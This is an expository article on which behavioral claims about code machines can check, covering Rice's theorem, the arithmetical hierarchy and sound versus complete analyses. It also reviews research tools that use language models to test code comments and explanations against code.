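# Which claims about what code does can be checked by machine, and at what cost

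## What makes a claim about code checkable

Program verification is the part of computer science that deals with showing whether a program does what someone claims it does, using methods that range from running the program once to a full mathematical proof. It checks behavioral claims, which are statements about what a program does when it runs, such as "it returns the largest number in the list", "it never divides by zero" or "it always finishes". Claims about the program's text, such as "it contains a while loop", or about somebody's intention, such as "its author wanted it for paging through search results", are not behavioral.

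An explanation of a piece of code, whether a colleague or a language model wrote it, consists largely of claims about what the code does. A machine can check some of these claims in a millisecond. Others take a specialist days, and for some kinds of claim no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. How hard a claim is to check depends mostly on its logical form, which is often unclear in English. For example, "It returns a sorted list" can be a claim about one call, all calls with short lists, or every possible call, and these need very different checks.

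### The four parts of a claim

A behavioral claim has four parts: a program, a set of inputs, an environment and a property. Take a small Python function, `chunk`, which cuts a list into consecutive pieces:

```python
def chunk(items: list[int], size: int) -> list[list[int]]:
    out = []
    i = 0
    while len(items) > i:
        out.append(items[i:i+size])
        i += size
    return out
```

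The expression `items[i:i+size]` gives the items from position `i` up to, but not including, position `i+size`, where Python counts positions from 0. Each pass of the loop appends this slice to `out` and adds `size` to `i`. The loop runs while `i` is less than the length of the list.

The program is this exact text, so changing `>` to `>=` makes it a different program, and different things are true of it. The set of inputs is the part that English descriptions most often omit. For example, "it splits the list into pieces of the given size" doesn't specify whether `size` may be 0 or −3, and the annotation `size: int` allows both. The environment is everything outside the text and the arguments that can affect a run, such as the Python version, the available memory, files on disk, or another thread that deletes things from `items` during the loop. The property is what must be true of the run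 or runs, such as that the result equals a certain value, that a certain event never occurs, or that the run ends.

Changing one part of a claim can completely change how it has to be checked. One run is enough to check "Joining the pieces in order gives back `items`" for a single call, but no number of runs is enough to check it for all lists of integers.

Here are seven claims about `chunk`, one for each tier. A tier is a group of claims about what code does that the same kind of check can settle with similar effort.

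- Output on a stated input: `chunk([1, 2, 3, 4, 5], 2)` returns `[[1, 2], [3, 4], [5]]`.
- Types: given a list of integers and an integer, whatever `chunk` returns is a list of lists of integers.
- Every input within a bound: for every list of at most five integers between 0 and 3, and every `size` from 1 to 5, joining the pieces in order gives back `items`.
- Exceptions: no list of integers and no integer `size` make `chunk` raise an exception.
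- Side effects: `chunk` leaves `items` as it was and does nothing besides returning a value.
- Every input, without a bound: for every list of integers and every integer `size`, if `chunk` returns, joining the pieces in order gives back `items`.
- Termination: `chunk` finishes for every list of integers and every integer `size`.

Some claims about what code does are false. A method that can check one claim can be useless for a similar one, for reasons that go back to the 1930s.

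### Questions that an algorithm can always answer

Kim (2024), in *Program Synthesis is $\Sigma_3^0$-Complete*, gives the standard definitions. A question about programs is decidable if some algorithm correctly answers "yes" or "no" for every program after finitely many steps. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm answers "yes" after finitely many steps whenever "yes" is correct, but may run forever when the answer is "no". The University of Scranton's *Notes on Webber's Chapter 18* gives the same distinction in programmers' terms. A decision method always returns true or false, while a recognition method returns true when it should and otherwise returns false or never returns.

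The standard undecidable question is the halting problem: given a program and an input, will the run ever end? Alan Turing's work, in print in January 1937, is the usual origin of the proof that no algorithm solves it, and the idea fits into four lines. Suppose somebody has written a function `halts` that takes any other function, always returns, and is always right about whether that function finishes. Now write:

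```python
def g():
    if halts(g):
        while True:
            pass
```

If `halts(g)` returns true, then `g` enters the endless loop, so `halts` was wrong. If it returns false, `g` skips the loop and finishes, so `halts` was wrong again. No such function can exist. (A careful version of the proof hands `halts` the source code of `g` and shows that a program can get hold of its own source. The contradiction stays the same.)

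Halting is still semi-decidable, because one can run the program and wait. If it halts, the record of the run proves that it does. *Intersection Types and (Positive) Almost-Sure Termination* (2020) describes this record as a finite certificate that a machine can check. Not every program that runs forever has such a certificate. If every one did, one could search for both kinds of certificate at once until one turned up, which would decide the halting problem, and that is impossible.

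### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that the undecidability of halting is typical of questions about what programs compute. In its usual modern form, the theorem concerns partial computable functions, which are the functions that programs compute, left undefined wherever the program never finishes. For any set C of such functions, the question "does this program compute a function in C?" is decidable if and only if C is empty or contains every partial computable function. Rice's own version concerned sets of numbers that a program can list. If some such sets have a property and others lack it, no general method can tell from a program whether its set has the property.

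The proof turns any checker into a solver for the halting problem. Suppose a tool could decide, for every program, whether that program computes the same function as `chunk`. Take any program `a` and any input `x`, and write:

```python
def t(items, size):
    run(a, x)
    return chunk(items, size)
```

If `a` finishes on `x`, then `t` behaves exactly like `chunk`. If `a` does not finish, `t` never returns, whereas `chunk` returns at once when given an empty list. The tool's answer about `t` would therefore settle whether `a` halts on `x`, and since no tool can do that for every `a` and `x`, this tool cannot exist. The same argument works with any program that has the property in place of `chunk`, provided that a program that never returns lacks the property. If a program that never returns has the property, the argument applies to the property's negation.

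*A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* gives a sharper form of the theorem than "undecidable". For every non-trivial property, either the halting problem or its complement reduces to that property. Which one reduces tells us whether no general method can refute every false claim or no general method can confirm every true one. A program that never returns does not compute the same function as `chunk`, so no general method can refute every false claim that a program does the same as `chunk`. But a program that never returns does satisfy every claim of the form "if it returns, the result is right", because it has no result to be wrong, so no general method can confirm every true claim of that form.

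Rice's theorem concerns methods that work for all programs, so it still leaves room for a good deal of automatic checking. Rice himself added: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." For one fixed program and one fixed property, the question is even decidable in the technical sense, since either the algorithm that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is correct, but we still have to find out which.

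Restricting the language can also help, but ruling out endless loops is not enough. Rice showed that the result still holds when every program under consideration always finishes, and also for the primitive recursive functions, roughly those that a program can compute with loops whose number of passes is fixed before they start. So in a language without endless loops, every program finishes, but whether a program returns 0 for some input is still undecidable. Deciding such questions requires a stronger restriction, such as a fixed finite memory or a finite set of inputs.

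A tool may also give no definite answer. Georgia Tech's *Static Program Analysis*, a set of lecture notes on examining programs without running them, describes analyzers that return TRUE, FALSE or UNKNOWN, where TRUE and FALSE are always right and UNKNOWN makes no claim either way. According to the notes, analyzers more commonly give "one-sided" answers, where TRUE means true and FALSE means either false or not established. Such a FALSE counts as "undecided" rather than "refuted". These answers are easy to misread, and the notes say the documentation should make clear which one is definite.

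### Events: printing, raising, deleting

Rice's theorem applies only to properties of the function a program computes, meaning which inputs lead to which results. Two programs that return the same results for the same inputs compute the same function, even if one is a thousand times slower and deletes a file along the way. Slides from Brown University call a property "extensional" if programs that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. Properties that are not extensional fall outside the theorem and may be decidable or undecidable. An example from Harvey Mudd College course material is whether a Turing machine ever uses more than 500 cells of its tape on a given input. This is decidable because the machine has only finitely many configurations within 500 cells, so a simulation will eventually show it stopping, repeating a configuration (and therefore looping forever),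 or leaving the 500 cells.

So for claims about exceptions, printing or network calls one cannot just cite Rice. They need their own argument, and it consists in putting the event after a simulated computation:

```python
def t():
    run_quietly(a, x)
    raise ValueError
```

`run_quietly` simulates program `a` on input `x`, discards anything `a` prints and catches any error it raises. The function `t` therefore raises `ValueError` if and only if `a` finishes on `x`, so an algorithm that decided "does this program raise `ValueError`?" for all programs would also decide the halting problem. If the last line were `print("done")` or a file deletion instead, the same would hold for those events. In *What is static program analysis?*, Might concludes that one can make predicting almost any behavior equivalent to predicting whether a nearly identical program terminates.

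One might suspect that the trouble comes entirely from programs that fail to finish. The Georgia Tech notes contain a construction that disposes of this. In their version a program sets `x` to 0, picks a random number `r`, runs a given Turing machine for `r` steps, and sets `x` to 1 if the machine has reached its final state. Whether `x` always ends with the same value then depends on whether the Turing machine ever halts. With an exception as the event and `r` as the input, it becomes:

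```python
def u(r):
    if finishes_within(a, x, r):
        raise ValueError
```

The function `u` finishes for every `r`, since it simulates only `r` steps of `a` on `x`. But some `r` makes `u` raise an error exactly when `a` finishes on `x`. So claims about exceptions can be undecidable even for code that is guaranteed to finish.

### Six logical forms

Some undecidable claims are harder to check than others, and the arithmetical hierarchy ranks them by counting quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for every". The count covers only the alternating, unbounded quantifiers in front of a statement that a machine can check outright, such as "`p` finishes on `x` within `t` steps". One "there is" gives the level $\Sigma_1$ (papers often add a superscript 0), one "for every" gives $\Pi_1$, and "for every … there is …" gives $\Pi_2$. According to Kim, the $\Sigma_1$ questions are exactly the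 semi-decidable ones, the $\Pi_1$ questions are those where a search eventually finds every "no", and a question in both classes is decidable.

A program is partially correct if its result is right whenever it finishes, and totally correct if it also always finishes. *Towards Assurance-Driven Architectural Decomposition of Software Systems* (2021) describes partial correctness as a relation between a precondition (what the inputs must satisfy), a postcondition (what the result must satisfy) and an implementation. The relation has to hold only if the implementation terminates. A claim of the form "No input triggers E" is a safety claim, which means a claim that something bad never happens.

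The table assumes that the program `p` is deterministic, that claims about "every" or "some" input range over infinitely many inputs, and that a machine can check whether a given result is right. The last two columns cover what observing a single finite run can establish on its own.

| Claim | Quantifiers | Level | Reason | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
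| `p` returns `y` on `x` within `t` steps | none | decidable | Run `t` steps and look | yes | yes |
| `p` returns `y` on `x`, with no time limit | there is a `t` | $\Sigma_1$ | Waiting finds the result if there is one | yes | only if the run ends some other way |
| Some input triggers event E | there are `x` and `t` | $\Sigma_1$ | A search over all inputs and step counts finds the event if it ever occurs | yes | no |
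| No input triggers event E | for every `x` and `t` | $\Pi_1$ | It is the negation of "some input triggers E" | no | yes |
| Partial correctness | for every `x` and `t` | $\Pi_1$ | One finished run with a wrong result is a counterexample | no | yes |
| `p` halts on every input | for every `x` there is a `t` | $\Pi_2$ | "For every input" stands in front of a $\Sigma_1$ claim | no | no |

If a search for an event runs each input to completion before trying the next, it will get stuck on the first input for which the program runs forever. To avoid this, the search can interleave inputs, running the first for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on. The search eventually covers every pair of input and step count.

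The claim that a program halts on every input is in a different class of difficulty. Even an oracle that instantly answered every $\Sigma_1$ question would only let us find the programs that fail this claim by search. Kim puts total correctness on the same level, with the practical difference that a finished run with a wrong result immediately refutes a claim of total correctness, whereas a run that has not finished yet refutes neither claim.

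Rice's paper explains most of why the universal claims all have "no" in the column for confirmation. Rice described a general way to list the programs that have a property, by running all programs at once and listing each one as soon as its output so far includes one of a prepared stock of finite sets. He conjectured that every semi-decidable property of the sets in question comes from a procedure like this, and the Rice-Shapiro theorem confirms it. For functions, the theorem means that if a semi-decidable property holds of a function, it already holds of some finite part of that function. No finite collection of results can establish that a function "returns the right pieces for every list", so no general method can confirm this claim for every program that satisfies it. A proof about a particular program's loops may still confirm the claim for that program.

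Bounded quantifiers don't count toward a claim's level in the arithmetical hierarchy. The claim about lists of at most five integers between 0 and 3 covers 1,365 lists and five sizes, or 6,825 calls. The claim that `chunk` finishes on all of these calls is $\Sigma_1$, no harder than a single halting question, and it becomes decidable with a step limit on each call. Kim finds a similar drop in level in program synthesis, the task of finding a program that meets a given specification. Whether such a program exists is a $\Sigma_3$ question in general, but a $\Sigma_1$ question when the specification covers only finitely many example inputs.

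A program's environment can also make claims harder to check. The table covers programs that have all their input at the start, as `chunk` does. A server or an interactive program keeps receiving input while it runs, so the claim "it finishes whatever the user types" has to hold for every infinite sequence of future inputs. *Proving programs terminate using well orderings, Ramsey Theory, and Matrices* (2011) places termination of such programs above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

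### Finite memory

In principle, none of this applies to a real computer, because its memory is finite. A deterministic machine with n bits of memory, cut off from the outside, has at most 2ⁿ states. If it has not stopped after 2ⁿ steps, it has been in some state twice and will repeat the same sequence of states forever. Running it for 2ⁿ steps therefore decides whether it halts. The inputs must also fit into memory, so there are finitely many of them, and every row of the table becomes decidable.

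But even a million bits of memory, about 125 kilobytes, has 2 to the power of a million possible states, a number with 301,030 digits, and no computer can go through them one by one. Finiteness helps only when there are few states or inputs, or when a tool can handle enormous numbers of states as a group. Otherwise, a question that is decidable in theory may still take too much computation to answer. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* belongs to a line of work, begun by Borchert and Stephan, that looks for counterparts of Rice's theorem for Boolean circuits. Circuits are finite, so trying every input would settle any question about what one computes, and the open question is how much computation an answer requires.

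Finite memory also affects whether some claims are true. A program that keeps adding to a list can run forever on an idealized machine, but on a laptop it eventually fails with an out-of-memory error. Whether the program "never raises an exception" therefore depends on the machine, which is a reason to treat the environment as part of the claim.

### Sound and complete checks

A check is sound if it never confirms a false claim, and complete if it confirms every true one. Neither property alone makes a check useful, since a check that always returns "undecided" is sound and one that always returns "confirmed" is complete.

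*The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations* states that, unless memory is finite, no method of program verification can be sound, complete, fully automatic, and guaranteed to produce an answer. Every real tool lacks at least one of these properties. Proof assistants are not fully automatic, because a person must supply the hard steps. Open-ended searches for a counterexample may never end. Most static analyses, which reason about code without running it, give up completeness. Bug finders usually give up soundness as well, to run faster and raise fewer false alarms.

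The Georgia Tech notes give an example of a sound check that confirms the function `(16*y + 3) * (2*x + 1)` always returns an odd number. The analysis tracks only whether each value is "even", "odd" or "unknown". `y` is unknown, but 16 times anything is even, and adding 3 makes it odd. `2*x + 1` is odd for the same reason. Odd times odd is odd, so the analysis confirms the claim for infinitely many inputs in a handful of steps. An analysis that tracks only signs, however, cannot confirm that `x + (-x)` is always 0. If `x` is positive, then `-x` is negative, and the sum of a positive and a negative number could be positive, negative or zero. The analysis doesn't record that both numbers came from the same `x`, so it returns "undecided" even though the claim is true.

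This kind of incompleteness can be erratic. *Completeness in static analysis by abstract interpretation, a personal point of view* (2022) mentions that giving a tool more precise information about the inputs can stop it from proving something it could prove before, which surprises its users. Type systems are incomplete too. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives the example of `fun x -> x x`, a one-line function that applies its argument to itself, which practical type systems reject even though it isn't nonsense.

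Terms such as "sound" can mislead because their meaning depends on the claim being checked. In *Engineering a Formally Verified Automated Bug Finder* (2023), "sound" means that every bug the tool reports is a real bug. For someone proving the absence of bugs, "sound" means that the tool misses none. Both uses follow the definition above, the first for the claim "there is a bug" and the second for the claim "there is no bug". The terms "false positive" and "false negative" take the bug finder's point of view. In *Static Code Analysis with CodeChecker* (2024), a false positive is a warning about correct code, and a false negative is a bug without a warning. According to the same source, it is usually possible to reduce one by allowing more of the other.

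A check is also sound only relative to a mathematical description of what programs in the language do. If that description omits something the real system does, a sound check can confirm a claim that fails on the actual machine. *Software is infrastructure* reports that some researchers openly advocate "soundy" analyses, which are sound except for certain language features that are too demanding to treat properly. Anyone relying on such an analysis needs to know whether the program uses any of those features.

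### Cost and reliability

A claim's level in the hierarchy doesn't determine how hard it is to check. A decidable claim can take longer than the age of the universe to check, and a claim from the $\Pi_2$ row can be easy to check for a given program, such as the claim that a function with no loops or calls finishes. Comparing checks therefore requires measuring them, and it is best to measure each kind of resource separately.

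Machine time is the processor time and memory that the check uses. Setup is the one-off work needed before the check can run, such as installing the tool, rebuilding the program's dependencies, or replacing a live database with a stand-in. Model calls are requests to a language model to turn the English sentence into a formal one, propose a step of a proof, or judge the code directly. Human work is what a person still has to do, such as writing a specification, supplying a missing fact about a loop, or reading through warnings. These kinds don't convert neatly into each other, because processor time is cheap and easy to buy, while people who can write correctness proofs are expensive and hard to find.

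Reliability has three measures: false confirmations, where the check confirms a false claim; false refutations, where it refutes a true one; and undecided cases, where it stops without an answer, runs out of time or has no method for the claim. False confirmations should be a share of the false claims and false refutations a share of the true ones, while undecided cases can be a share of all claims. Overall accuracy can hide these errors. If 90 out of 100 claims are true, a check that confirms everything is right 90 times out of 100, even though it confirms all ten false claims.

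Running a program on chosen inputs is better at refuting claims than confirming them. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) repeats the old rule that testing may reveal errors but cannot show their absence. A counterexample from a test is about as strong as evidence gets, provided the test correctly expresses the claim. If the claim covers all inputs, a pass leaves it undecided, though slightly more plausible than before. Recording that pass as "confirmed" can therefore lead to a false confirmation even when the tool works correctly.

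Checking the bounded claim about `chunk` takes 6,825 calls, which need a few lines of setup and well under a second of machine time, with no human work afterwards. Without the bound, machine time is no longer the main requirement, because a person or a model has to find the fact about the loop that lets a proof succeed.

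## From an English sentence to a check

A computer can run `chunk` on 6,825 inputs in under a second, but somebody first has to decide what each result should look like. They have to translate an English sentence into a test or a formal specification, a claim written in a language with exact meaning. Every later check works on the translated claim, so even a flawless tool can't catch a translation error.

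### The steps of a translation

Suppose somebody explains `chunk` like this: "It splits a list into pieces of the given size. It's meant for paging through search results, and it leaves the original list alone."

The first step is to split the explanation into single claims, because some may be true and others false. This explanation makes three claims, about the pieces, the purpose and the original list. Splitting can introduce errors. In "for a positive size it finishes and returns all the items", the condition "for a positive size" applies both to finishing and to returning all the items, and a careless split drops it from the second claim.

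The second step is to set aside claims that are not behavioral, here the one about search results, which gets no verdict.

The third step is to supply the inputs and the environment. The sentence about the pieces mentions neither, and most readers will assume a positive `size` and no other thread changing the list during the call. The fourth step is to choose the logical form: does the claim cover one call or all of them, and does it include a promise that the function finishes? The last step is to write the result down, for example as a test:

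```python
def check(items, size):
    pieces = chunk(items, size)
    assert sum(pieces, []) == items
    assert all(len(p) == size for p in pieces[:-1])
    assert all(1 <= len(p) <= size for p in pieces[-1:])
```

Each `assert` raises an error if its condition is false. The first checks that joining the pieces gives back the original list. The second checks that every piece before the last has exactly `size` items, and the third checks that the last piece, if there is one, has between 1 and `size` items.

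This test already depends on an interpretation of the words "of the given size". The call `chunk([1, 2, 3, 4, 5], 2)` ends with the piece `[5]`, which has one item instead of two. A programmer who knows such functions expects that, but the English sentence could equally well describe a function that drops the leftover item or pads the last piece.

A `size` of 0 causes a different problem. The loop adds 0 to `i` on every pass, so for any list with at least one item it appends empty pieces until the memory runs out. Whether this makes the sentence false depends on which inputs it covers and whether it promises that `chunk` finishes. Here are four reasonable readings:

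| Reading of "splits a list into pieces of the given size" | True of `chunk`? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| For every `size` of at least 1, every piece has exactly `size` items | no | `chunk([1, 2, 3, 4, 5], 2)` ends with `[5]` |
| For every `size` of at least 1, every piece has `size` items, except that the last may have fewer | yes | the loop takes `size` items at a time until the list runs out |
| The same for every integer `size`, if `chunk` returns | yes | with a `size` of 0 or less it returns only for an empty list, and then there are no pieces |
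| The same for every integer `size`, and `chunk` always returns | no | `chunk([1], 0)` never returns |

So the same sentence is true of the code on two readings and false on two. Always choosing the most generous reading hides real mistakes in an explanation, but if we always choose the strictest, we will reject claims that any reasonable reader would accept. A workable policy is to set some conventions in advance, such as "the claim covers the inputs that the documentation allows", and to store the chosen reading with the verdict.

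### Tests that a model writes from a comment

By 2024 researchers were using language models for most of these steps. In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) had three models each write comments for the same 180 Java methods, then checked all 540 comments by hand. At least half of the comments by StarCoder, an open model, contained an inaccurate statement, as did about a third of GPT-3.5's and a fifth of GPT-4's. These models are long out of date, so the rates are of historical interest, but the way the paper sorts the errors is still useful.

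Some errors concerned intent. For example, one generated comment allowed every compression method in a list, while the human-written comment allowed only four, and nothing in the class showed the restriction. Other errors were references to a method that didn't exist. The two most common kinds of error misdescribed what the method does. In one, the model was wrong because it hadn't seen code that the method calls. In the other, it had seen the relevant code but still got the behavior wrong, for example by describing an exception that the method never raises. Running the method can expose errors of these last two kinds.

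Kang and colleagues also tried nine existing detectors on 141 of the GPT-3.5 comments. Four look for inconsistencies between code and comments (two of them by asking GPT-3.5), four measure textual similarity, and one looks for wrong answers in question-and-answer conversations. None had a statistically significant relation to accuracy. The lowest p-value was 0.156, so chance alone would produce a relation at least that strong about once in six tries.

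Their own approach had GPT-3.5 list the testable properties stated in a comment, in the form "when this condition holds, the method does that", and write three tests for each. The model received the method's name and arguments, some information about its class and a few example tests, but not the method's body. A model that reads the body may write tests that match the code rather than the comment.

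The numbers of passing and failing tests then give a score. Suppose a test passes with probability $p_1$ if the comment is accurate and with a lower probability $p_2$ if it isn't. If the tests are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by $p_1/p_2$ for each pass and by $(1-p_1)/(1-p_2)$ for each failure. Taking logarithms and rescaling turns this into the number of passes minus $w$ times the number of failures, where $w$ is a positive weight. The best results came with $w$ above 10, so one failure counted for more than ten passes, which makes sense because a single false statement was enough to make a comment inaccurate.

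The score was related to accuracy (p below $10^{-9}$), but it didn't cleanly separate accurate comments from inaccurate ones. Given one accurate comment and one that misdescribed the code's behavior, it ranked the accurate one higher about 67% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. One possible cutoff would have removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and 28% of the accurate ones.

Many of the remaining errors were translation errors. One comment marked a method as deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The model turned this into the claim that calling the method has no effect, and the resulting test failed although the comment was right. In another case the tests failed because they needed a file that was missing from the environment.

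### A second implementation as a cross-check

A test that fails can mean that the comment is wrong or that the test is wrong. Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, separate the two cases by having a model write a second program from the same documentation. Their tool, also named CASCADE, works in these steps:

1. A model lists the behavior that the documentation describes and writes a test for each item. If the tests don't compile, the model gets up to three attempts to repair them.
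2. The tool runs the tests on the existing code. If all of them pass, it stops without reporting anything.
3. Otherwise the model gets the class with the body of the method removed and writes a new body from the documentation.
4. The tool runs the same tests on this new code and compares the results.

| Existing code | New code | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | the test shows no disagreement |
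| fails | fails | the test is probably wrong, so the tool ignores it |
| fails | passes | the existing code probably disagrees with its documentation |
| passes | fails | the new code is probably wrong, so the tool drops the whole case |

The tool reports an inconsistency if at least one test fails on the existing code but passes on new code that follows the documentation, and no test does the reverse. In one Java library, the documentation of `startsWithAny` described the comparison as case-insensitive, but the existing code was case-sensitive. A test that requires "HELLO World!" to start with "hell" therefore fails on the existing code and passes on the new code.

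To measure CASCADE's reliability, Kiecker and colleagues searched 4,474 changes to open-source Java projects by hand for cases where developers had corrected a false description without changing the code. They found 71 inconsistent pairs of code and documentation that they could still run. The 71 corrected versions and 743 other methods from the same classes made up 814 consistent pairs. On the 71 inconsistent pairs and their corrected versions, 88% of CASCADE's reports were right (its precision), and it found 21% of the inconsistencies (its recall).

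The second implementation accounts for most of the precision. Without it, the tool reported every method with a failing test, and precision was only 0.60, with a recall of 0.59. The full tool's recall is 0.21, so a method it doesn't report has to count as "undecided". The paper also notes that passing all the tests does not strictly confirm consistency.

The cross-check also has a weakness that more computing time will not remove. The same model writes the tests and the new code from the same text, so it can misread an ambiguous sentence the same way twice. Both false reports on the balanced pairs happened this way. Suppose a model takes "pieces of the given size" to mean that `chunk` drops a leftover item. It then writes a test that requires `[[1, 2], [3, 4]]` for the five-item list. `chunk` fails this test and the new code passes it, so the tool reports an error in a sentence that most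 programmers would accept.

### Why precision falls when errors are rare

Half of the pairs in that first comparison were inconsistent, much more than one would expect in a maintained project. When Kiecker and colleagues reduced that share to 10%, the same tool's precision fell from 0.88 to 0.39, while its recall stayed the same.

The base-rate formula explains the fall. Let $b$ be the share of pairs that are inconsistent (the base rate), $r$ the recall, and $f$ the share of consistent pairs that the tool wrongly reports. Out of all pairs, the tool correctly reports a share of $rb$ and wrongly reports a share of $f(1-b)$, so

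$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

CASCADE wrongly reported 31 of the 814 consistent pairs, so $f$ is about 0.038. With $r = 0.21$ and $b = 0.1$, correct reports make up 0.021 of all pairs and wrong ones 0.034. The precision is therefore 0.021 / 0.055, or 0.38. The measured 0.39 is the median over 1,000 random samples. If 1% of the pairs were inconsistent, the precision would be about 0.05, with roughly eighteen false alarms for each real error reported.

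A small part of the fall comes from the other 743 methods, which produced false alarms at a slightly higher rate than the 71 corrected versions. The corrected versions produced only two, and at that rate the formula gives 0.45 for the 10% mix. Kiecker and colleagues counted the 743 methods as consistent because the developers had left their documentation alone while correcting another method in the class, so a few of the apparent false alarms may be real errors that nobody has fixed yet.

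By the same arithmetic, the absence of a report is only weak evidence that a pair is consistent. If 10% of all pairs are inconsistent, so are about 8% of the pairs that CASCADE doesn't report.

On live projects, the tool found 13 inconsistencies worth reporting to the maintainers, who have since fixed 10. In the nine projects that the paper lists, 30 of the tool's reports were correct, including minor ones, and 44 were false alarms, a precision of 0.41. The tool used an older and weaker model here than in the main experiment.

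### Asking a model for the verdict

A much simpler method is to show a model the code and the sentence and ask whether they agree. Kiecker and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1-mini, the model that CASCADE uses, and four versions of the question. Precision was between 0.53 and 0.59 on the balanced pairs, where guessing gives 0.50, and between 0.10 and 0.20 on the 10% mix, where guessing gives 0.10. The model flagged 58% of the consistent pairs as inconsistent when asked whether code and documentation were consistent, but 42% when asked whether there was an inconsistency. When only the pairs flagged under at least three of the four versions were reported, precision on the balanced pairs rose to 0.61 and recall fell to 0.37.

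Much of the trouble is that models flag documentation that isn't false. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary prompts on 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java. LLaMA 3.1 70B flagged 90 to 97% of the functions as inconsistent with their documentation, depending on the prompt and the language, and GPT-4.1 flagged 82 to 91%. Many of the flags were for documentation that left out some detail of the code, which makes it incomplete but not necessarily false.

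Telling the model to ignore details missing from the documentation hardly helped, and it still flagged 98% of the functions in a test set of 52. DocPrism instead has the model answer three separate questions: whether the documentation describes something the code doesn't do, whether the two contradict each other, and whether the code does something the documentation leaves out. An ordinary program then deletes the answers to the third question. This cut the share of flagged functions to 14% on the small set and 17% on the large one, where a human check found that 63% of the flagged functions were truly inconsistent with their documentation. In about half of the false reports, the model had misread the code or the documentation, and in another third it lacked information about a function that the code calls. Running the code avoids the second problem, because the called function runs too.

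Xu and colleagues also confirmed inconsistencies in 211 of the 1,991 functions, or about 11%. The true share must be higher, because they examined only the flagged functions. The 10% mix in the CASCADE experiment was therefore fairly realistic. Xu and colleagues also show that results on artificial data can transfer badly to real code. C4RLLaMA, a model that other researchers had trained specifically to detect inconsistencies, had a precision of 0.83 on a collection that pairs comments with code from a different version of the same project, but 0.08 on code and comments that really occur together.

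Another way to use a model as judge is to look for contradictions in its answers. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, start from a model's explanation of how to fix a bug. They create variants of the faulty program, some that keep the bug and some that change it, and have the model explain how to fix each one. Then they ask the model whether each new explanation applies to the original program. The answer should be "yes" if the bug is the same and "no" otherwise, and too many wrong answers count against the original explanation. On 1,756 explanations that people had labelled, the method had an average precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.64.

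The average correlation between the method's verdicts and the labels was only 0.39, where guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. If one treats these averages as a single result, they are consistent only if roughly three quarters of the explanations were wrong. At that base rate, a tool that rejected everything would already have a precision of about 0.75. The method also can't catch a model whose answers consistently support the same mistake, as Nguyen Tung and colleagues acknowledge.

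### Turning a model's reasoning into facts

A model's answer usually comes with reasons, and a tool can check whether the answer follows from them. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a model explores a code base and answers a question about it. Another model call turns the explanation into facts in Datalog, a logic language for writing facts and rules that derive more facts. One fact might be that the variable `data_` has no value yet at line 375, and another that its contents reach `buffer` at line 2538. A Datalog engine then checks whether the facts meet a condition that a person wrote for that type of question.

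The first experiment used 20 bugs in which a C++ program reads a variable before giving it a value. The condition requires a variable without a value in one place, a use in another, and a flow of data from the first to the second. The model explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The engine validated only 18 of these at first, mostly because the translating model had left out facts from the explanations. Running the translation five times and pooling the facts raised this to 36, with at least one validated explanation for 13 of the 20 bugs. The engine validated none of the 12 explanations that people had judged invalid.

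The second experiment tested whether the model could tell if two pieces of code do the same thing. The model was wrong about 8 of 20 hand-picked pairs, and the check caught 6 of these errors. In one, the model's answer relied on `has_value()` and `IsEmpty()` being exact opposites, while the check treats functions with different names as different. Being this conservative also made the check reject three correct answers, including one about a `switch` statement rewritten as a chain of `if` statements. It returned "not equivalent" for 17 of the 20 pairs, and a check that always returned this would have caught the same six errors. The only evidence that the check can tell good reasoning from bad is therefore the three pairs it accepted, all of which were equivalent.

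An explanation is correct only if its facts are true of the code and its conclusion follows from them. Sistla and colleagues verify only that the conclusion follows, and leave verifying the facts to future work. If the translating model reports a data flow that doesn't exist, the engine will reason correctly from a false premise. Pooling several translations makes this more likely, because the condition for the variable bugs requires only that certain facts be present, so each added fact, true or false, makes it easier to meet. Compilers and static analyzers can extract many facts of this kind directly from the code, which would remove the model from that step.

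### Comparing the specification with the sentence

A translation can also be too weak. Suppose the test for `chunk` contained only its last two assertions, which check the sizes of the pieces. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list would pass, since an empty list has no pieces of the wrong size. Model-written checks often have this weakness. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) had models insert assertions into correct programs. With the largest model they tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 90% of the assertions were well formed and 63% held whenever the correct program ran, but the assertions scored only 26% on rejecting faulty variants of the program.

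An easy way to screen tests is to run them on faulty versions of the code. A test that passes on `chunk` and also on versions that skip the last item or return nothing establishes very little. But it may still be an accurate translation of a vague English sentence, so one also has to compare the test with the sentence.

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) checks a formal specification against the English requirement by translating the specification back into English. One model is given only the specification and describes what it guarantees. A second model compares this description with the requirement and judges whether both express the same guarantee. The first model is not given the requirement, because a model that has just read "remove the front element" tends to interpret the specification that way. In one example, the specification for such a function kept everything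 except the last element. The first model described it correctly, and the second flagged the difference.

The test of the method used 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a specification. Of these, 362 were in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and the rest were in the proof assistants Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. Nearly a third of the pairs contain a specification that was rewritten without changing its meaning, so a judge can't succeed just by spotting edits. A judge's score is the average of the share of faithful specifications it accepts and the share of defective ones it rejects.

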